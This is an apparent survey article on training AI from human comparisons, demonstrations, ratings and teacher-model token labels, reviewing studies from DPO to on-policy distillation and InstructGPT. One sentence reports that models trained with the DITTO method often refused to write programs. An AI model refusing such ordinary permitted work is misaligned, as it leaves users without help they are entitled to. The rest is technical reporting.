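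Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, keep the labels and train a reward model on them, so each label also informs the scores of similar states. Their method, SURE, repeatedly trains a policy and then chooses the next state to label by

score = ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about the state, and ρ is larger if the agent can easily get from that state to ones that currently look valuable, or if the state is common in the data. Suppose a remote alley has σ = 1 and ρ = 0.001, and a street near the door has σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01. The alley scores 0.0005 and the street 0.002, so the program asks about the street, even though the reward model is less uncertain there.

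Zhang and colleagues measured how many labels an agent needed to earn 95% of the return it would earn with every reward known. In a large maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of the states, compared with 2.88% for random choice. The figures were 0.20% and 2.25% in a medium maze, and 0.71% (roughly 1,400 of 200,000 recorded steps) and 7.06% in a running task. In a task with two rooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the states.

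Dense rewards may thus be far more detailed than a learner needs, which helps explain how a few hundred comparisons can replace them. But these labels were exact numbers for single steps, which people are bad at giving. The method is better suited to rewards that come from expensive measurements, such as laboratory tests of possible drugs, than to rewards based on human judgement.

### What simulated judges leave out

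Simulated judges make large experiments cheap and easy to repeat, and many methods have been tested only with them. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed from 2012 to 2024 were tested with people other than the researchers themselves.

Because an error-free judge is consistent by design, researchers often add artificial errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes the five types in B-Pref, a widely used set of simulated judges:

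- A stochastic judge chooses at random, with better odds for the better clip.
- A myopic judge gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- A mistaken judge gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate.
- A skipping judge refuses to compare two clips if both are poor.
- An equal-preference judge calls a tie when the rewards are close.

People's errors depend on what the clips look like, so *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models judges who make more mistakes when two clips look alike. Two runs can look alike but differ greatly in reward, for instance if one robot arm presses much harder than the other. A person might have to guess which run is better, but a modelled judge whose errors depend only on the reward gap would rarely choose wrongly.

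People may also judge by a different rule from the one the program assumes. Most simulated judges add up rewards, but the experiments with the delivery game suggested that people judge more by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried to reduce this mismatch by training people to use one rule or the other. When the program assumed regret, the learned rewards produced near-optimal behaviour more often if people had been trained to judge by regret. Training people to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results, so they can't easily learn to answer as most simulated judges do.

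Agents can still perform nearly as well when the comparisons come from real people instead of a simulated judge. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on simulated and human comparisons for seven robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with the simulated judge and 75.5 with people. Scores on most tasks hardly changed, but the score on one walking task fell from 108 to 91.

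These scores come from the same reward that the simulated judge uses, so every human disagreement with that reward counts as a loss. Some volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* rejected clumsy but high-scoring movements, and their preferences would have lowered an agent's score. The researchers had no formula for scoring the backflip, so they could judge it only by watching.

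## Language model experiments with human comparisons, ratings and demonstrations

Few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can write an email. With text, a person can often supply either a demonstration or a comparison, and the usual case for comparisons is that judging a text is easier than writing it. A reader may see at once which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one. For this to make comparisons the better training signal, four things have to be true:

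- A comparison costs a person less than a written answer.
- A program needs fewer examples to learn to judge than to learn to write.
- Some of the answers on offer are close to what the person wants.
- Knowing which answer won is enough to work out what matters to the person.

Human-written answers and human comparisons can cost similar amounts. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1 for an answer and $0.67 for a comparison. These prices come from different projects and presumably refer to short texts. A legal opinion would cost far more to write, but judging one might also require a lawyer.

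### A judge can be simpler than a writer

A program can learn from comparisons without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model's own probabilities in place of hidden scores:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic function of β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

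Here π(A) is the probability of answer A under the model in training, π₀(A) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the starting model. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is 80%.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training through a reward model works better than this more direct method, even though the extra step adds no human judgements and, by the data-processing inequality, can only lose information. They prove that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring rules and training finds the best version of each.

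In practice, the two routes gave different results. The researchers trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and algorithm for both routes. For the direct route, they applied DPO to the human comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward model route did better by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same as the researchers reduced the amount of data. Training with the reward model could also improve a policy that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons.

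Both routes took the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on more posts doesn't seem to explain it either, since nearly tripling the number of posts on the reward model route barely helped. The reward model still improved the directly trained policy when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the improvement doesn't depend on unusually varied data.

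Swamy and colleagues propose that a judge of outputs is simpler than a policy that produces them. A judge of the delivery robot's runs only has to check whether the parcel arrived and what the robot damaged on the way, while a policy has to pick the right move at every corner. If a network learns a simple judge first, reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best according to some simple judge. Two results support this proposal. Ordinary reward models predicted unseen human choices better than models whose scores had to take the form of token probabilities. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

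### Where the advantage disappears

If this explanation is right, a reward model should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, each summary had two words, which left almost nothing to plan, and the reward model added only about 1 percentage point.

The second task used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order in the generated summary. Judging summaries perfectly by this measure would require the reference summary for every post, and a model that had the reference could copy it. The reward model did not improve the score on this task, although another round of direct training still raised it slightly, so there was room to improve.

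The theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough data. The gap showed no sign of closing, which the researchers attribute to having far too few comparisons. They describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems fair. But the explanation concerns what a network can learn from comparisons it already has, and a rule that is simple for a network may still be tiring for a person to apply to two long texts.

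### Four emails against 500 comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, a person can only choose between the answers shown. Suppose someone writes two-line emails with no greeting, and the model offers two long drafts that both open with "I hope this message finds you well." If the person picks the shorter draft, that choice is evidence about length but not about the greeting, since both drafts have it. DPO then makes the chosen draft more probable, including the greeting.

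Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) compared demonstrations with pairwise preferences in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. One of the researchers wrote demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training on four demonstrations with a method called DITTO worked better than training on all 500 comparisons. Adding more comparisons did not narrow the gap.

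The researchers then took the pairs from a version of the model already trained on the demonstrations. The drafts were now closer to what the person wanted, and the comparisons did help, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 comparisons. Even at ten seconds each, that many would take almost an hour and a half.

This result relies on labels from one person, who had helped design the method. Each win rate came from only 20 pairs of outputs, so its standard error could be as high as 11 percentage points. The test also put comparisons at a disadvantage because the pairs came from a fixed model, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's behavior as it improved.

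DITTO does use fresh outputs. It first trains the model briefly on the demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes that the person's own text is better than any of them and that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, the improved model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. When Shaikh and colleagues had the model write all its answers at the start instead, DITTO's win rate fell from 70% to 57%. The method still trains on comparisons, but no person has to make them. Ibarz and colleagues similarly generated extra comparisons from expert play in Atari.

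There is broader evidence that DITTO works than that it beats training on comparisons. The researchers trained models on seven texts from each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, and GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded most like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its match-ups against other methods on average, and behaviour cloning won 65%. However, the DITTO models tended to lose other skills and often refused to write programs.

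In a separate study, 16 people each provided four example emails and then chose between new emails without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 69% |
| Behaviour cloning | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the person wrote and revised | 47% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27% |

People did better by showing what they wanted than by describing it, even though many of them were doctoral students used to writing prompts. The program offered them a draft from GPT-4 to edit, and they often changed nearly half of it. Editing a draft takes less work than writing one, and unlike a comparison, it can introduce something the model would never have produced. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models can probably imitate four examples in a prompt much better.

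### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

A larger experiment suggests when each signal is worth paying for. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples, varying the split between demonstrations and comparisons. The tasks were summarising, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, spending most of the money on comparisons worked better. In three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

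Leaving out demonstrations entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave only the answer even when told to work step by step, and training on 10,000 comparisons hardly improved its accuracy. Using a tenth of the budget or less for demonstrations raised results by 15–20% on mathematics and similar tests.

The DPO formula helps to explain this. Doubling an answer's probability counts the same whether the starting probability was one in ten or one in a billion, but in the second case the model will still almost never give that answer. Training can also satisfy the formula by making the rejected answer rarer. A few demonstrations make worked solutions common enough for comparisons to refine them. Weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model also helped a little.

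These experiments treated a demonstration and a comparison as equal in cost, which is roughly right at the human prices above. They also used only direct methods such as DPO. The results may understate how useful comparisons are, because using a reward model gave better results from the same comparisons in the summarising experiments.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Public data sets of ratings and of preferences usually cover different answers, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the format or the content. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, collected both for the same answers. Annotators saw two answers to a prompt and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why.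 They could reject both answers but could not call a tie. Three to five people annotated most tasks.

At first, people's preferences agreed only moderately, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. This filtering is bound to raise agreement, so the final figures don't show that people are more consistent when they compare responses than when they rate them.

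Wang and colleagues used the data to train reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers. To give stronger preferences more weight, they multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
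| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences without strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to preferences | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

Training on ratings worked about as well as training on preferences labeled by strength, and training on both worked slightly better. Converting ratings to preferences added nothing, so the annotators' direct comparisons seem to contain information that their ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

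However, the combination's advantage of 0.7 points is tiny, or about 20 of the 2,985 tasks, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report. Cleaning the data had a larger effect than choosing between ratings and preferences. The best score in the table fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the 10% of disputed pairs were left in, and to 92.3 when every annotator's judgement was included.

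Wang and colleagues also report a result that fits the idea of a simple judge. They trained some chatbots directly on the preferences and others through their best reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-corrected test of general helpfulness, the best direct method scored 41.1 and the best reward model method scored 57.6. The reward model was also trained on the ratings, so the two approaches did not use quite the same human data.

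### What a win is worth

The strength of a preference matters because training one model on many questions involves trade-offs. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one, an improvement worth 100 to the user. Model B has slightly better wording on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but the user is far better off with model A.

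Researchers have proved that no algorithm can reliably choose the best model for a person from comparisons alone. Two people may agree, for every prompt, on which answer is better but disagree on which prompts matter most, so that different models are best for them. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm will choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

The frequency of choices does little to separate large differences in quality from small ones, because nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice and a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it. Most data sets also contain only one judgement per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models, which had 1.7 million comparisons of just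 130 models. They argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers to one question, but not when improving one answer makes another worse. In one DPO run by Whitfill and Slocum, for example, the loss on 27% of the test examples ended up higher than at the start.

One study asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took about 6–10% longer per pair than a plain choice. In a small test, labellers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training with the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training with plain choices.

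Full training had more mixed results. On new pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), barely more than chance. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Plain choices did better on style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. A method that concentrates on important differences should produce roughly this pattern, but the gains are small. The amounts also depend on each labeller's private scale. Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for the spread of each person's amounts, which corrects for some labellers being more generous overall but not for disagreements about which improvements are valuable.

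### Ten comparisons for one person

Comparisons can quickly identify an answer that one person likes if the program already has suitable answers to choose from. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 20 answers to a question such as what to cook for dinner. For variety, they had it write half of them for different interests that a user might have. Their program, UserAlign, describes each answer with 64 numbers and assumes that the user's liking for it is a weighted sum of those numbers.

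UserAlign shows the user its current highest-ranked answer next to the one that might beat it by the largest margin, given the user's choices so far. After each choice, it discards all the weights that would have predicted the opposite. Treating every choice as free of error is risky but fast. The researchers justify it by arguing that people usually have clear preferences in a short session about one task.

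The experiment tested the method with 960 people recruited online. Some chose by their own taste, and others played a character. The table shows how often people preferred the selected answer to the model's default answer on the food questions.

| Selection method | Own taste | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, 5 comparisons | 79% | 83% |
| UserAlign, 10 comparisons | 86% | 89% |
| Random pairs, 10 comparisons | 77% | 78% |
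| Random answer, no comparisons | 44% | 44% |

UserAlign also did better in a similar test with 40 images per question, though by only 3 points after 20 comparisons when people followed their own taste.

Singling out one of 20 answers takes only 4.3 bits, so five error-free comparisons could in principle be enough. The email experiment set a much harder task, because the model had to learn to write new texts in someone's style. Pădurean and colleagues note that UserAlign can only find the least bad answer if none of the 20 dinner ideas appeals to the user, and that it starts again with the next question. People may have favoured the selected answer at the end partly because they had already chosen it several times.

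### Human and synthetic comparisons at the same price

A developer who wants general helpfulness rather than one person's style can also have a language model make the comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0011 per comparison from GPT-4o. For $400, a developer could get about 360,000 comparisons from GPT-4o at that price, or about 600 from people at $0.67 each.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preferences at equal cost. Synthetic preferences achieved high win rates with budgets of $200 to $400. Human preferences needed a budget about 100 times larger to match them on helpfulness, and did not match them on summarising at any budget tested. One widely used collection of human data did much worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter.

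These results weaken the argument from cost, since the cheapest comparisons no longer come from people. Human judgement is still necessary, though, because a language model's choices reflect what it has already learned about good answers. They can't show that a particular person dislikes greetings in emails unless that person has somehow said so.

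## Language model experiments with per-token labels from a teacher model

A language model can also replace the expert who labels every step. This removes most of the labeling work that DAgger requires of people, and much of the inconsistency that Laskey and colleagues found in human labels. A large model can label thousands of tokens at once, and it gives essentially the same labels for the same text as long as its weights stay fixed.

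In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, treated distillation as a form of DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. They first tested whether the teacher could usefully take over a translation the student had started. On a standard measure of translation quality, the student scored 28.6 alone and the teacher 33.8. When the teacher finished translations the student had begun, the score was 31.4, so the teacher could partly make up for a poor start.

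### Grading the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer, and the program records the probability the student gave each token.
2. The program runs the teacher over the same answer to get the probability that the teacher would have written each token at that point. The teacher writes nothing itself.
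3. Each token's score is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

Suppose the question is "What is 7 + 3 × 2?" and the student's answer begins "First add 7".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
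|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| add | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The large penalty falls on "add", where the answer goes wrong. The "7" continues the mistake but gets a slightly positive score, because it naturally follows "First add". Thinking Machines Lab shows a real case in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

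If π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, the training minimises the reverse KL divergence between them:

reverse KL = sum over all tokens v of π_S(v) × [ln π_S(v) − ln π_T(v)]

This is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Calculating the whole sum takes a lot of computation, so the program usually estimates it by reversing the sign of the score for the token the student wrote. For the three tokens above, the estimates add up to 3.17.

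The sum weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL, which behaviour cloning on teacher-written text minimises, weights it by the teacher's probability. The choice matters for words the student rarely writes. If the teacher would write "multiply" but the student gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, on-policy distillation will often penalise "add" but almost never reward "multiply", because the student rarely samples it.

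DAgger's expert would have supplied the word "multiply". A teacher that only grades the student's choice is closer to a dense reward. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that on-policy distillation is a special case of reinforcement learning with a reward at every token.

### Faster than reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to copy 400,000 answers from a stronger model. It then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The laboratory estimates that reaching 70% through more copying would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute as the distillation. The higher figure includes the compute needed to generate the answers, while the lower one assumes they already exist. Neither includes the compute used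 to train the teacher, and both extrapolate to about 2 million copied answers, which the laboratory did not try.

The Qwen3 team had earlier reported a similar saving in a separate experiment, though the figures are not directly comparable. Starting from a student that scored 55.0% on the same test, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

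The laboratory also compared the two methods from the same starting point. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute, but producing the teacher had required the reinforcement learning run. The laboratory interprets this to mean that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which takes little compute to pass on once found.

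A teacher can also restore a lost skill. Qwen3-8B scored 85% on an instruction-following test but answered only 18% of questions about a company's internal documents. After training on a mixture of those documents and ordinary chat, it answered 36% of the questions, but its instruction-following score fell to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

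### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the original DAgger scheme to models that fix faults in real software. Each turn is one action, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. The teacher takes a shrinking share of the turns but labels all of them. The labels require only the teacher's text, so the method also works when the teacher is a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

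The students had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. 2,338 tasks were available for training. The table shows how many of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
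| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger led on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks for the smaller student and 17 for the larger one. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, it led by one task and three tasks, respectively. DAgger was ahead in each comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The reinforcement learning result is hard to interpret because training used only 293 tasks. Part of what the students learned from the teacher was to submit a fix at all. The untrained 4B model did so in 52% of its runs, and every method that used the teacher raised this to at least 97%.

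DAgger helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B student solved 20 of 100 test tasks with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation. According to the researchers, a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck, so the teacher mostly grades runs that have little chance of success. When the teacher takes some of the turns, more runs make progress.

Behaviour cloning showed signs of the drift that the theory of compounding errors predicts. On the student's own runs, its reverse KL from the teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.13 with more training. With DAgger, the reverse KL stayed near 0.10.

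### Better teachers that don't help

A teacher with higher scores can be useless or even harmful. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-1.5B, with two teachers. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other, R1-Distill-7B, was a larger model from the student's family. It scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student learned nothing useful from it.

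The researchers then made JustRL-1.5B the student. With its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. The two R1-Distill models apparently make nearly the same choices when they continue the student's text, and distillation copies those choices whatever the teacher's test scores. The researchers conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student hasn't and must reason similarly enough for the student to follow.

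Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, found a similar pattern in seven pairs of models. In two pairs, the teacher was the student model after further reinforcement learning, and the students closed 71% and 77% of the accuracy gap. With the five larger teachers, students closed only 13% to 48% of the gap, and training stalled while student and teacher still disagreed. But the largest gain in accuracy, 22.8 points, came from one of these larger teachers, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning and was much more accurate than its student.

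Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results by first training the student on text the teacher had written. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tried the same remedy in two settings, where it either made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, offer a partial explanation. In a simplified model, if the student writes a token that it gave a probability of p, one small update changes that probability roughly in proportion to

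score × p × (1 − p)²

For the same score, a token with a probability of 0.001 therefore moves about 150 times less than one with a probability of 0.3. Tokens that the teacher scores highly but the student rarely generates hardly change.

Updates also interfere with each other because all tokens share the same network. When an update included only one token, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score. In normal training, this happened only about half the time.

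In one pair of models, the student and teacher used different markers to end an answer. The student's marker received a score of −22.5, and in a sample of 200 positions it had by far the largest effect on the other tokens. Training discouraged the student from using its own marker but didn't teach it to use the teacher's, and its answers became long and repetitive. The teacher still gave high probabilities to the repeated text, so the two models' predictions matched well by the usual measure. Switching to forward KL where the student was unlikely to write the teacher's preferred tokens improved average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

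### Labels on text that has already gone wrong

Li, Zuo and colleagues tested whether the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, as DAgger requires. They cut off the student's long answers at various points and let the teacher continue. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. It became unstable at limits of 10,000 and 15,000, and at 15,000 the instability began at the end of the answers and spread toward the start.

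*Knowing When to Teach* (2026) describes a related problem, "Teacher Drift," in which even a teacher with extra information increasingly follows the student's wrong reasoning as errors build up.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a student only on problems it often failed, so that most of the text the teacher graded contained errors. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. They left out a ninth configuration, whose result they attributed to recovery from earlier damage. The size of the loss is very uncertain. Most tests used 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −20, −7 and 0 points. With a weaker student and simpler problems, the same program raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%.

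*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends on-policy distillation for tasks that a student almost never solves, because the student would rarely earn a reward for success. It adds that the student may need some ordinary training first so that it can produce well-formed attempts. The two positions are compatible if the teacher can still turn the attempts it grades into correct solutions, which becomes less likely as the attempts get longer.

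### A teacher that has seen the solution

A model can be its own teacher if it gets extra information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a mathematics problem, then put the correct solution in the same model's prompt and had it grade each token of the answer. This matched the accuracy of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. Part of the saving came from cutting off training answers at 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 for GRPO.

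Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that on-policy self-distillation can make models that reason at length before answering less accurate. It lowered the average accuracy of all five such models they tested on competition mathematics, by up to 17% in relative terms. The trained models did as well as before, or better, when they had to answer within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worse when they could use more than 30,000.

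A comparison with one small student points to the extra information as the cause:

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger model | 39.2% |
| Larger model that sees the solution | 35.0% |
| The student itself, seeing the solution | 30.8% |

A teacher that can see the solution tends to give low scores to words that express doubt. In one attempt that ended correctly, the larger model gave the word "but" a score of −12.7 when it could see the solution. Training with this teacher reduced the student's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while training with the same teacher without the solution barely changed it. The student doesn't have the solution and may need to express doubt to notice its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that using these words less caused the drop in accuracy. Showing the teacher only the final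 answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

### More labels or a better teacher

*SRPO* (2026) argues that dense labels supply more bits of information per answer, which "translates directly" into learning from fewer samples.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, ran an experiment that separates the number of labels from their quality. They wanted to train the best possible 1.7-billion-parameter model using a fixed set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They either trained this student directly with reinforcement learning or distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into it, with or without first training the teacher on the problems.

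| Training of the student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the original teacher | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher after reinforcement learning | 79.3% | 25.2% |

Both teachers labelled every token, but training with the original teacher gave worse results than direct reinforcement learning with a single reward per answer, while training with the other gave better results. The ranking was the same with Llama models and in a programming test, although in the programming test the original teacher was only slightly worse than direct reinforcement learning. A teacher with 14 billion parameters was no better overall than the one with 8 billion. The comparison kept the number of problems equal but not the compute, and the larger teacher takes more compute to train.

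The researchers conclude that sparse rewards suit models that can explore, while dense labels suit passing on what a teacher has learned. A stronger model receives sparse rewards more often, but a small student can also learn from them after distillation. After distillation with half of the problems, reinforcement learning on the other half raised the student's MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%. The same amount of further training on the first half raised it by only 0.3 points.

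Other results also suggest that more labels don't necessarily provide more useful information. *TIP* (2026) finds that tokens the student has already mastered carry almost no signal. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that per-token labels spread the training over many unimportant tokens and couldn't replace scores for whole steps. Li, Zuo and colleagues let the teacher grade up to 64 possible tokens at each position instead of only the one the student wrote, and accuracy hardly changed. They also found that grades from R1-Distill-7B separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as those from JustRL-1.5B, although only JustRL-1.5B improved the student. The number of labels helps explain how fast a student can copy a suitable teacher, but it doesn't predict whether copying will make the student better.

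### What the teacher never learned

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", but only relative to the teacher model. A low value means that the teacher would probably have written much the same text, including any faults in it.

A student can still overtake its teachers in some cases. Yang, Liu and colleagues compare the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before reinforcement learning, and exaggerate the difference:

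ln(target) = ln(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [ln(teacher) − ln(reference)]

Each term is the log probability of an answer, and λ is greater than 1. If reinforcement learning raised the probability of an answer from 0.2 to 0.4, λ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.57, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers made several specialists by training copies of one model with reinforcement learning in different subjects, then distilled them back into the original. With this method, the combined model outperformed every specialist in its own subject. However, the rewards that trained the specialists had already determined the direction of the change, and the formula extends that change without new evidence that a larger one is better.

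Human preferences also have to come from outside the teacher. A teacher that opens every email with a greeting will penalise the student for leaving it out, and the student can't learn from more of the teacher's labels that a particular person dislikes greetings. The person would first have to express that preference, for example through a few demonstrations or comparisons. A model that had learned it could then act as the teacher.

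## What developers report about training deployed language models

Companies that release language models usually train them on several signals in sequence, and some publish the order and how much of each they used. A developer typically changes the model, the data and the algorithm together and publishes the version that worked, so these reports are better evidence of what developers chose than of why it worked.

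### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to copy them.
2. Labellers ranked several model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
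3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores.

The reward model scored every step in the robot and Atari experiments, but here it gives one score to a whole answer. The only signal at each token is a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Comparisons don't set a zero point for the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted them to make the written demonstrations' average score zero.

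About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and any two of them agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Agreement was 77.3% in a second group, who had produced no training data. If two labellers err independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement means that each picks the worse answer about 16% of the time, so one comparison provides at most 0.36 bits of information. Some of the disagreement presumably reflected taste rather than error. To save money, most training comparisons were labelled by only one person, so one can rarely tell from the data where people would have disagreed.

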